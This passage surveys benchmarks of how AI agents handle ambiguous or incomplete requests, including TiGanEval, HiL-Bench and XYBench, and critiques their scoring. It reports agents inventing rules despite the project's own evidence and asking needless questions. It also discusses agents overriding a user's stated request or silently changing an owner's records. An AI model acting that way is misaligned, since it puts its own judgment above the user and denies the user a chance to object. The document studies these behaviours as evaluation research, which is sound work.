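The comparison favours Saparina and Lapata's model, however, because it had trained on 1,026 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini received only written instructions. It could have learned which three kinds of ambiguity to expect and how the benchmark's queries are usually written. AmbiQT is a fairer test because the model had not trained on its ambiguous database questions. The model found all the readings for 49.1% of them, against 38.2% for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters that had only instructions. Its lead was 11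 points, down from 56 on AMBROSIA, where the two models scored 74.1% and 18.3%. The larger model also had higher precision on AmbiQT. Training clearly helped the small model, but size helped too, and Saparina and Lapata did not report AmbiQT results for GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

The drawback of listing more readings is clearest on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The trained model found all the listed answers for 61.0% of ambiguous questions. On clear questions its recall was 90.9%, but its precision was only 40.7%, so most of its answers were not in the answer key. Whether the model gave several answers or one depended largely on the mix of training examples. When Saparina and Lapata trained it without the extra ambiguous examples, its precision on clear questions rose to 82.1%, but it found all the listed answers for only 15.5% of ambiguous questions.

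Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, it is better to give too many plausible readings than to make a mistake silently. This is reasonable when the user can compare the answers before any of them is acted on. It doesn't help an agent that has to alter the only copy of a file, because the agent must choose one reading or, where the test allows it, ask a question.

A long list of readings can also contain duplicates. When asked for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, the trained model offered five readings, four of which meant the same thing. In a separate check, people judged that about nine in ten of the written readings matched the corresponding answers. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that they did not test whether users prefer such lists to a single answer or a clarifying question.

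### IntentGrasp

In *IntentGrasp*, Yin, Li and Carenini (2026) combined 49 existing datasets from 12 domains into a multiple-choice test that lists up to ten possible intents per item. Many of the original labels made little sense on their own, so they rewrote about 2,000 as full statements. The label "uses", from a dataset about why scientists cite papers, became "To use data, methods, etc., from the cited paper." The wrong options are other labels chosen at random from the same dataset. Each item has at least one correct option, and the score is F1 over the options the model selects.

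None of the 20 models Yin and colleagues tested reached 60% on the main set of 12,909 items. On a harder set of 470 items, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 16.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 11.7%. Seventeen of the 20 models scored below the 15.2% expected from random guessing. The researchers put human performance at about 81%.

The results on the harder set are weak evidence that models fail to understand intent. Yin and colleagues built it from items that every open model had failed on its first attempt, so those models were almost certain to score low. GPT-5.4 was not used to select items, but it also scored below chance, so it must have favoured particular options that the key marks as wrong. Those options may be tempting mistakes or may be as good as the official answer. Choosing items that many models fail also picks up items with wrong labels. For example, if 3% of the main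 set were mislabelled, that would be about 390 items, and a model that understood them perfectly would fail them all.

The human figure is inconclusive because nobody took this test. Yin and colleagues estimated the figure mostly from how often the original annotators had agreed with each other, averaged over whole datasets. Agreement may well have been lower on the 470 items that the models failed.

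The old datasets also determine what "intent" means here. More than a quarter of the main set is monologues, such as news reports and scientific papers, where the task is to say what the writer was trying to do and nobody is asking an assistant for anything. Most items have only one correct option, and the harder set averages 1.01 correct options per item. A reasonable reading that the original annotators didn't record therefore counts as a mistake, as it would in a test with one answer per question.

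Training on these labels raised Qwen3 4B's score on the main set from 38.1% to 70.5%. Yin and colleagues also trained versions that each left out one domain, to test whether the skill carried over to it. In daily life, the largest domain, the score rose only from 50.3% to 55.1% when training excluded that domain, but exceeded 85% when training included it, so most of the improvement there depended on examples from the same domain. A model trained on such examples learns the annotators' labelling habits as well as what users tend to want.

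## Benchmarks that withhold information and let the model ask

A benchmark that lists several readings doesn't need to say which one a particular user had in mind. Other benchmarks fix one intended task, hide part of it, and check whether a model can recover the hidden part by asking. Most of them follow the same recipe:

1. Take a full specification, the complete description of a task that models can already do.
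2. Remove part of it.
3. Give the shortened version to the model under test and the original to a simulated user, a language model that plays the user.
4. Let the model ask questions.
5. Score the result against the original.

In a spreadsheet task, the full specification might be "put every date in day-month-year order and delete rows that repeat an invoice number". The model receives only "clean up this spreadsheet". If it asks about duplicates, the simulated user tells it to delete them, and a checker then tests for both changes.

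If a benchmark starts with tasks that models can do, later failures are less likely to come from lack of skill. For its coding and tool-use tasks, *LHAW* kept only those that every reference model had solved at least once in three attempts. It either deleted text or replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". The vague phrases could be harder for agents than the deletions, because agents often made confident but wrong guesses about what the phrases meant.

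*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple version of this method, in which one request for clarification reveals the whole original goal. This tests whether an agent notices that something is missing, but "please clarify" works as well as a precise question. In most of the other benchmarks, the simulated user answers only what the model asks.

To find out how much asking helped, an evaluator can run the same tasks without questions, with questions, and with the full specification:

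share of gap recovered = (S_ask − S_hidden) / (S_full − S_hidden)

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withholds requirements for 100 software projects and lets the model question a simulated client. The projects are based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6% of projects without asking questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when given the complete requirements. Asking therefore recovered 43 of the 69 percentage points lost to missing requirements, or 62%. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% after asking. Li and colleagues did not run it with complete requirements, so its 33 failures could come from poor questions or from poor programming.

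A model can also obtain an answer without understanding it. In a separate run, Li and colleagues quizzed each model about the requirements. Even when the client had fully disclosed a hidden requirement, the models answered questions about it incorrectly 2.8% to 6.4% of the time.

### A hidden task and an evolving user

Dai and colleagues separate finding the task from doing it. They describe the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of someone who has to act without seeing the whole situation. At turn t the situation is

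s_t = (x*, i_t, h_t)

Here x* is the intended task, which never changes; i_t is what the user currently has in mind; and h_t is the conversation so far. The assistant sees only h_t.

In one shopping task, the product the user will eventually want, x*, is a toy excavator for children aged three and over, and the user opens with "I need something to keep him busy". After each exchange, a language model that is given x* rewrites i_t, the user's current preferences, moving them towards x* only as far as the conversation justifies. If the assistant asks what the boy likes, i_t might come to include construction vehicles. Another language model writes the user's replies from i_t and may reply that the user has no preference yet. This resembles an undecided user more closely than a simulator that can answer every question from the start. But the rewriting model is given the user's eventual preferences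 in advance, which nobody could know for a real undecided person.

The assistant can keep asking for up to 15 turns or commit to a task at any point. After each turn, the model also ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is x*. It does this in a separate thread, so the candidates never enter its conversation with the user. Dai and colleagues stop there, without running the chosen task, and calculate four measures:

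- **CommitAcc@1** is the share of conversations in which x* ranks first when the model commits.
- **CommitRank** is the normalized rank, r = 1 − (k − 1)/14, where k is the position of x* in the list.
- **CommitReward** is 1.5r − 0.02T, where T is the turn at which the model commits.
- **TotalIG** (total information gain) is H_0 − H_T, the fall in the model's uncertainty. H = −Σ b_c log b_c / log 15, where b_c is the probability the model gives to candidate c. H is 1 when all candidates are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain.

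Suppose a model commits at turn 2 with x* in fourth place. Its normalized rank is 1 − 3/14, or 0.79, and its reward is 1.5 × 0.79 − 0.04, or about 1.14. If it commits at turn 8 with x* in first place, its reward is 1.5 − 0.16, or 1.34. Moving x* up one place adds 0.107 to the reward, about as much as five turns subtract, so the reward favours asking as long as the questions improve the ranking.

The reward also gives a lot of credit for near misses. Ranking the right item fourth earns 79% of the credit for rank, even though a user who wanted the excavator would get a different toy. On the vaguest professional tasks, GPT-5.4 earned a higher reward than Qwen3.5 397B (0.85 against 0.74) but ranked the right task first much less often (22% against 39%). In shopping, GPT-5.4 earned 0.71, the same reward that a random ordering, which would put x* eighth on average, would earn at turn 2.

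TotalIG measures how much more certain a model has become, whether or not it is right. Qwen3.5 9B had the highest TotalIG in shopping, 0.29, but ranked the right product first in only 16% of conversations. Dai and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning. In their before-and-after comparison, accuracy rose from 15% to 24% while TotalIG fell from 0.29 to 0.15. The smaller gain in certainty was an improvement, because the model was confidently wrong in 19% of conversations, down from 53%.

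With the vaguest openings, average CommitAcc@1 was 22% to 32% across the three domains. Some models committed very early, including GPT-5.4, which averaged 1.2 to 2.4 turns depending on the domain and had a TotalIG of about zero in shopping. Claude and Gemini models took roughly four to six turns. Longer conversations did not guarantee a high score, since Qwen3.5 9B took six to nine turns and had one of the lower scores. The set-up may also affect when a model commits. In a smaller shopping study with more concrete requests, GPT-5.4 continued for 10 to 12 turns.

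The 48% that people reached is not directly comparable with the 22%, because the fifty participants played the assistant for only five products and the simulated users opened with concrete requests. On the same products, the best model reached 37% and the median was about 25%. The standard errors are 7 points for people and 6 for the best model, so people's lead over that model could be chance, though their lead over the typical model is less likely to be. Results also depended heavily on the product. Only one model ever found the right travel mug, while most models found the dog treats more often than people did.

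Dai and colleagues also gave the models transcripts of conversations that people had conducted, and median accuracy rose from 25% to 49.5%. With these transcripts, the models usually did about as well as people, which suggests that the models' main weakness was the questions they asked.

### How the candidate list changes the difficulty

A random guess is right one time in 15, but how much a model can improve on that depends on how similar the other 14 candidates are to x*. One hint may be enough if they are very different, but even a good conversation may not separate them from x* if they are nearly identical. For shopping, Dai and colleagues used the first 14 results of an Amazon search for similar products. For the other two domains, a language model created the candidates by altering details of the original task, such as the closing date of a property deal.

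This may explain why clearer openings helped much less in shopping than in other areas. Between the vaguest and the most concrete openings, average accuracy rose from 28% to 88% in professional work and from 32% to 78% in coding, but only from 22% to 28% in shopping. The concrete opening for the excavator mentions a child who loves big construction vehicles, but many toys from the same search would fit that description.

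A list of candidates can also reveal the answer, for example if the original reads more naturally than the altered copies. To check for this, Dai and colleagues had a model rank the candidates without any conversation. It put x* first for 3.2% of professional tasks and 6.9% of coding tasks, not clearly better than the 6.7% expected by chance. They did not report these figures for shopping tasks.

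The test is harder when the model can't see the list of items. Four yes-or-no questions can identify one item among 15, because four answers distinguish 16 cases, but choosing the right questions requires knowing how the items differ. Without the list, a model may ask about colour when the products differ in brand. A shopping agent that can search the catalogue before asking has an easier task.

### Detecting a gap, asking about it and using the answer

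*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores the finished work instead of a ranking. It uses 500 GitHub issues that human annotators had judged sufficiently specified, which GPT-4o then shortened by removing details such as code snippets and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user. It could answer questions from the full issue and say which files needed changing. To any other question, it replied that it didn't have the information.

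To test whether models could detect missing information, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model either the full or the shortened issue and let it decide whether to ask. They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions.

| Model and encouragement to ask | Asked about a full issue | Did not ask about a shortened issue | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 8% | 44% | 74% |
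| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 3% | 18% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 0% | 81% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 24% | 9% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 93% | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Llama asked almost every time and Qwen never asked, but they made the right decision about equally often. A benchmark with only shortened issues would have scored Llama at 94% and Qwen at zero. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only one of these models that both asked fewer needless questions and failed to ask less often when the instructions encouraged it to ask. The test counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would be scored as if it had not noticed the missing information.

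The researchers measured question quality by how much new information the model obtained, which they estimated by comparing numerical representations of the text before and after the conversation. Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179 with an average of 6.0 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with 4.0. Claude tended to explore the code first and ask only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug would be unlikely to know.

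The test of whether models used the answers required them to ask questions, because most models otherwise went straight to work. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. These percentages don't measure how much of the gap between working without asking and having the full issue was closed by asking. A model that solves 40% of issues without asking, 45% with asking and 50% with the full text reaches 90% of its full score but has closed only half the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 also explored the code extensively and tried several solutions when it could not ask, so part of its 89% reflects good guesses and programming skill.

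### Gaps that appear during the work

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which most gaps become apparent only after the agent has started, whereas a shortened request often looks incomplete from the start. Annotators put 1,131 "blockers" into 300 programming and database tasks, usually three to five per task. Of these, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, a database question may ask about "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick one is. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the blockers in database tasks when it could read the task but not explore the database, and 61% when it could do both.

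Trinh and colleagues accepted a task only if models almost always failed it without help and at least one model usually solved it when given all the answers. The agent can send questions to a tool, where another language model compares each one with the recorded blockers. If the question matches a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer; otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

The main measure, Ask-F1, applies the F1 score to the model's questions. Precision is the share of questions that match a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolve.

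An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80%. If only those four questions match a blocker, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The table gives percentages for three of the four models tested.

| Model and domain | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
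| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |

The share of tasks solved falls so much partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. Suppose an agent resolves each of four blockers with an independent probability of 0.6 and never makes a programming error. It would resolve all four in 13% of attempts. HiL-Bench counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so this agent would score about 34%. Claude's fall from 91% to 39% on database tasks is therefore roughly what one would expect from its 61% recall. GPT-5.4 has a more serious weakness, since it left most blockers unresolved, with a recall of 23%.

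### The software around the model

An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task has a full version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

To succeed, an agent had to complete the original task and respect all its original constraints, including any that the shortened request left out.

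| Version of the task | Completed | Respected constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

With the constraints missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full information, but none of the 2,880 runs counted as a success. In one scheduling task, the missing constraint was a ban on using certain protected information. A careful agent might suspect some rules like this. But when every run fails, the score mostly reflects the missing rule, and an evaluator can learn little from it about which agent is more careful.

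Nobody answers the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that stops to ask usually leaves the task unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the full task. This raises success from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals are missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints are missing, because agents rarely asked about rules that nobody had mentioned. The estimate assumes that the user's reply restores everything that was missing, which real replies often won't do.

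The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked. They asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs with the NullClaw harness, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna were the top two models on fully specified tasks, but came fourth and fifth of five on underspecified ones.

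Question rates are unstable on other tests too. On underspecified office tasks, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *LHAW*, which supplied the tasks, reports 87%, 79% and 32% for the same models on a larger selection of tasks. The different selections may explain part of the discrepancy, but the 56-point gap for Claude suggests that the set-up matters too. A published question rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness with particular instructions.

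### Needless questions

An agent can raise its score by asking about everything unless the benchmark penalizes questions. In *LHAW*, being able to ask raised the share of tasks solved in one tool-use set by 32 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Claude in only 73%. Instructions can change how often a model asks. When told that the user was very busy, Claude asked 124 questions across 300 runs, compared with 266 when told that the user was waiting to answer. Asking also helped less with the busy user, raising the average share of completed steps by 17 percentage points instead of 26.

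Dai and colleagues apply a penalty of 0.02 per turn, and in HiL-Bench every question that matches no blocker lowers the model's precision. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. With these values, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant, before counting a further reward for the share of blockers found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. But the researchers chose how heavily to penalize questions, and a user who hates interruptions would set the penalty higher.

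Deciding which questions are needless is also hard. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, classified 609 questions from all the models it tested. Of these, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about neither. Some of the 53% may still have been useful. When users wanted to review an action before the agent took it, agents asked in 78% of cases, mostly for confirmation. Many people would want to be asked before an irreversible step, such as deleting rows, even if they had already given the instruction.

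Asking a relevant question can also cause an agent to fail. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every run failed.

### Was the removed text what the user wanted?

The recipe treats the original specification as the user's intent, so every deletion is supposed to hide something the user cared about. *LHAW* tests part of this premise by running agents repeatedly on each shortened task. Of 233 deletions from office tasks, 146 made the agents fail every time, 54 led to varying results, and 15 did no harm because agents could infer what was missing. The remaining 18 created a new and valid task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". *LHAW* discards these 18 because an agent that followed the new request exactly would have failed.

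This check shows that the grader needed the missing text, but not that a user would have cared about it. If the grader looks for a file called "summary_final", removing that name from the instructions will make agents fail, even if the user would have accepted any sensible name. In Dai and colleagues' main shopping test, no actual person wanted the excavator. A parent might have been just as happy with another toy on the list, but an agent that chooses that toy fails. HiL-Bench requires each blocker to have a single correct answer, although one of its own examples is that "countries in the Middle East" can mean different things to different users.

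Agents should also find some missing details themselves, such as the file locations in *Ambig-SWE*, which are in the code. *JarvisBench* (2026) includes only missing details that are up to the user, such as preferences or permissions, and excludes facts that the agent should look up. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone agents a history of the user's behaviour and distinguishes between details they can infer from it and details that only the user can provide. By default, even the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the second kind.

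Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of their queries to decide what to remove from benchmark questions. They collected conversations in which three junior researchers used an AI research agent over two weeks, and compared the first and final versions of each query. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final version contained new information, most often limits on scope, technical terms or preferences about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of information from the benchmark questions. GPT-4o could tell the generated queries from human ones only 54% to 58% of the time, so the shortened queries look fairly natural, at least to that model.

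But the researchers in the study had rewritten their queries after reading the agent's first answer. They may have had some of the added details in mind from the start and thought of others only after reading the answer. A benchmark that removes a detail suggested by the answer and treats it as part of the original intent would penalise an agent for missing something the user had not yet thought of.

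Li and colleagues took their hidden requirements from conversations between freelancers and paying clients, so they have better evidence that the requirements mattered to someone. GPT-6 Astra selected the requirements to treat as critical, including some it inferred from context. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency, but the clients did not confirm the final list.

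## Needs the user has not stated or does not know

A clarifying question helps only if the user knows the answer. Suppose a bookkeeper wrongly believes that the duplicate rows in her workbook are typing errors. If an assistant asks her whether they are, she will say yes. If another sheet lists the firm's bank transactions, the assistant could check it and see that both payments went through. An evaluation of such cases can't use the user's answers as the ground truth, because those answers would repeat the user's mistake.

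### TiGanEval

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, built the benchmark TiGanEval around this problem. Their main example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the response failed to arrive. An agent that simply retries will therefore charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so they can't warn the agent.

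Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements:

- **Stated requirements** are what the owner asks for, based on a partial and sometimes mistaken understanding of the task. In the example, this is a retry after a timeout.
- **True requirements** are what the finished work has to satisfy, whether or not the owner knows about them. Here they include charging each order exactly once.
- **Inferred requirements** are the agent's working estimate of the true ones. The estimate starts from the instruction and can change as the agent reads files and runs experiments.

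The benchmark has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine-learning experiments. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 converted fully specified tasks into versions with an ill-informed owner, and human experts then reviewed and repaired them. Each task has five true requirements, and a program marks each requirement r as met (1) or unmet (0). The outcome is the product of the five marks:

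U = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

U is 1 only if the work meets all five needs. An agent is "outcome aligned" if its work meets all five when the owner has stated only some of them. The owner's first message covers none of the five in 39% of tasks and never covers more than two.

An agent can submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the simulated owner learns about one visible consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new message about it. The owner never sees the list of requirements or the score. The agent may ask questions, but the owner answers only from what they know and otherwise tells the agent to look for the answer in the project.

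Liu and colleagues ran each model in three conditions:

- **Literal:** the agent receives the partial instruction and must treat the owner's messages as the complete specification. It must leave other problems alone, even if fixing them would improve the project.
- **Partial:** the agent receives the same instruction but must treat the owner's messages as evidence, which may be incomplete or wrong about causes.
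- **Full:** the agent has the same guidance as in the partial condition, but the instruction states all five requirements.

### The cost of a partial instruction

The table gives percentages for the eight strongest of the twelve models. All figures are for the first submission, except in the column labelled as the fourth submission.

| Model | Requirements met, literal | Requirements met, partial | Requirements met, full | Tasks completed, partial | Tasks completed, partial, by fourth submission | Tasks completed, full |
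|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.1 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 41.6 | 84.1 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 34.7 | 68.8 | 92.2 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 47.5 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3 | 66.3 | 94.4 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 41.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
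| MiMo v2.6 Flash | 30.6 | 55.3 | 94.4 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

When these models received a partial instruction instead of a full one, their task completion rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, while the share of individual requirements they met fell by 23 to 43 points. As in HiL-Bench, the completion rate fell more because missing one requirement fails the whole task.

The loss in points also doesn't show how much of its original performance each model kept. GPT-5.6 Sol and MiMo v2.6 Pro both lost about 53 points, but MiMo still completed about a third as many tasks as it did with full instructions, and Sol only a sixth.

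Agents told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wanted met more requirements than agents told to follow it literally and infer nothing. The gap was 16 to 34 points at the first submission and 7 to 24 points by the fourth. No condition used an ordinary prompt that neither forbade nor encouraged inference, so telling a normal agent to treat instructions as evidence might help much less.

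Research tasks were harder than software tasks. An unstated software requirement often shows up as an error when the agent runs something. An unstated research requirement, such as a valid range or a spending limit, doesn't make anything crash, so the agent has to find it in the records. With partial instructions, the eight models met 56% to 81% as many software requirements as they did with full instructions, but only 30% to 66% as many research requirements.

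### Why feedback was not enough

The owner describes symptoms, and an agent has to work out the rule behind them. In one task, the owner reports that a program sometimes finishes reading a response without releasing its network connection. An agent that fixes only this case fails the task, because the full instruction requires the program to close each response exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops early, and never read from it afterwards.

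When the owner reported a problem with a requirement, the eight models fixed it in the next submission 45% of the time and in the one after that 15% of the time. The other 40% were still unfixed after both submissions, although the same models met 84% of those requirements when the instruction stated the rule. After the first submission, even the best model met only 17.6% of the remaining requirements before the owner reported a problem with them.

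Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with partial instructions, covering all twelve models, and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent invented a rule and kept it despite a different one in the project | 25% |
| The agent's own test run showed the problem, but it made no correction | 21% |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the general rule | 11% |
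| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10% |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5% |
| A fix broke a requirement that the work had already met | 4% |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24% |

The first five causes, which account for 72 failures, involve mishandled evidence. Only ten failures came mainly from believing the owner. Agents much more often relied on a rule they had invented or ignored their own test results, so more scepticism towards users would not fix most of these failures.

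More planning didn't help much either. Liu and colleagues had three models investigate the project and write a plan before editing anything. None completed more tasks. The share of requirements met rose 4 points for GPT-5.6 Luna but fell 13 points for Kimi K3 and 11 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

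### One hundred real coding sessions

Liu and colleagues also studied how often real users leave out requirements. They randomly sampled 100 sessions, averaging 17 user messages each, from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between users and coding agents. Annotators judged that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. In those sessions, they judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

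The 52% includes any requirement that the annotators thought the agent could have inferred from the session before the user raised it. The session included errors and results from the agent's own work, so the agent may not have been able to infer these requirements at the start. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, which can make a requirement look more predictable than it was.

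The other 48% matter just as much for judging TiGanEval, because users in real sessions often added things the agent could not have worked out and would have had to ask about or wait for. TiGanEval excludes such requirements, since every true requirement must be discoverable from the project. It therefore tests how well an agent investigates, and a good score doesn't show that the agent knows when only the user can decide.

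### XYBench

People also ask for help with an approach that won't get them what they want. Programmers call this the XY problem, in which someone wants X, assumes Y will achieve it, and asks only about Y. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) gives the example of a baker who asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes. The frosting slides because the cupcakes are still warm. The benchmark of the same name, from the research institute Ai2 and its partners, tests whether a model addresses the underlying problem.

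PyTorchKR's *XYBench* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes how the team collected 8,115 questions:

| Source | Questions | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 1,557 | Real programming questions where an answer or comment mentioned the XY problem |
| Stack Exchange | 184 | Real questions from 17 related sites |
| Hand-picked | 102 | Forum, Reddit and workplace questions about cooking, sewing and so on |
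| WikiHow | 6,272 | Questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from how-to articles |

For each question, the benchmark records the stated request and the intended request, a goal that an expert could infer from the context. For the Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted these two requests from the accepted answer and the three highest-scoring answers. GPT-5 then compared a direct answer with one aimed at the intended request, and the team removed questions for which the direct answer was good enough.

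The labels are more reliable for real questions than for synthetic ones. When people checked samples, all five items they reviewed were correct for 84% of the real questions, which come from Stack Overflow, but only 68.5% of the synthetic ones, which come from WikiHow. More than three-quarters of the benchmark comes from WikiHow, so an average over all questions would mostly reflect the less reliable labels.

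If someone asks how to parse XML, a structured data format, with regular expressions (patterns for matching text), a good reply might supply a pattern, explain that it can break on nested tags, and recommend an XML parser. An automated judge splits each reply into smaller units instead of grading it as a whole. The scores record whether the reply offers a solution to the user's underlying goal, focuses on that goal, and identifies the user's misconception.

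On Stack Overflow questions, the five models tested included a solution to the user's underlying goal in 59% to 71% of replies but focused on that solution in only 35% to 41%. The highest-scoring human answers focused on it 55% of the time. A user who asks about regular expressions but needs a parser may therefore get a long explanation of patterns, with the parser mentioned near the end.

When the models had to choose between two finished replies, they picked the one focused on the user's goal 71% to 84% of the time. XYBench takes this as evidence that models can recognise the better reply but don't write it. This may be true, but questions for which GPT-5 had rated a direct answer sufficient were already removed, so the remaining ones should favour the reply focused on the goal. Adding an instruction to correct any misunderstanding raised how often models identified misconceptions by 10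 to 22 points on Stack Overflow, but barely changed the focus of their replies.

### Overriding a request in the user's name

In both benchmarks, someone other than the user decides what the user needed. A model could therefore score well by overriding a request the user had good reasons to make. For example, someone who needs one value from a thousand identically formatted XML files may know about parsers and still want a regular expression.

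Long before AI assistants, users complained about people who tried to solve their underlying problem instead of answering their question. On *what is the xy problem*, a discussion page for users of question-and-answer sites, a commenter wrote in 2015, "I do not want people to solve my problem, just answer my question." Another commenter had asked whether a Java program could change the home directory for a single thread. He first got advice about using files in Java, and had to explain his whole situation before anyone told him the answer was no. His reasons for asking were sound, and a direct answer would have saved him time.

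In TiGanEval, the agent that designs a task must choose requirements that are "necessary for the outcome for any reasonable owner of the project". Human experts check that the owner's first message is plausible and that the evidence in the project supports one required behaviour for each requirement. The ground truth is therefore close to what an informed user would choose, although it is based on a reasonable owner rather than a particular one.

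This works well when the request defeats the owner's purpose. A shop owner who learned about the double charges would almost certainly want to prevent them. In another task, the owner suggests splitting database text at every comma, although some of the quoted values contain commas. An agent that departs from that suggestion is also doing what the owner wants.

The case for holding an agent to an unstated requirement is weaker when the requirement reflects only one reasonable way of running a project. In a task about nightly checks of computer settings, the owner, Marek, wants "a record we can audit". One true requirement is that deleting a baseline, the saved list of correct settings, also deletes its records. The project's past runs show this behaviour, but a reasonable owner who cares about audits might want to keep those records, and an agent that kept them would fail.

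In one run, Marek, the simulated owner, complains that the old records are still visible. But the benchmark's builders wrote the observation that prompts this complaint, and Marek is instructed to describe the problem this causes and ask for a change. He cannot say that he prefers the records as they are, so his complaint is not independent evidence of what an owner would want.

TiGanEval also scores only the finished work, so an agent that tells the owner about the double charges before changing the plan gets the same score as one that changes it silently. The difference matters little for a bug that nobody wants, but it matters a great deal for Marek's records, because an owner who knew about the deletion beforehand could object.

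XYBench's safeguards rely more on other people's opinions. Its real questions come with expert answers, but the experts and the people who voted on the answers are not the person who asked. The accepted answer is better evidence because the asker chooses it, but the benchmark combines it with the three highest-scoring answers. The highest-scoring answers focused on the supposed real goal only 55% of the time, even though they had helped to define it, so readers may often have valued a direct answer as well.

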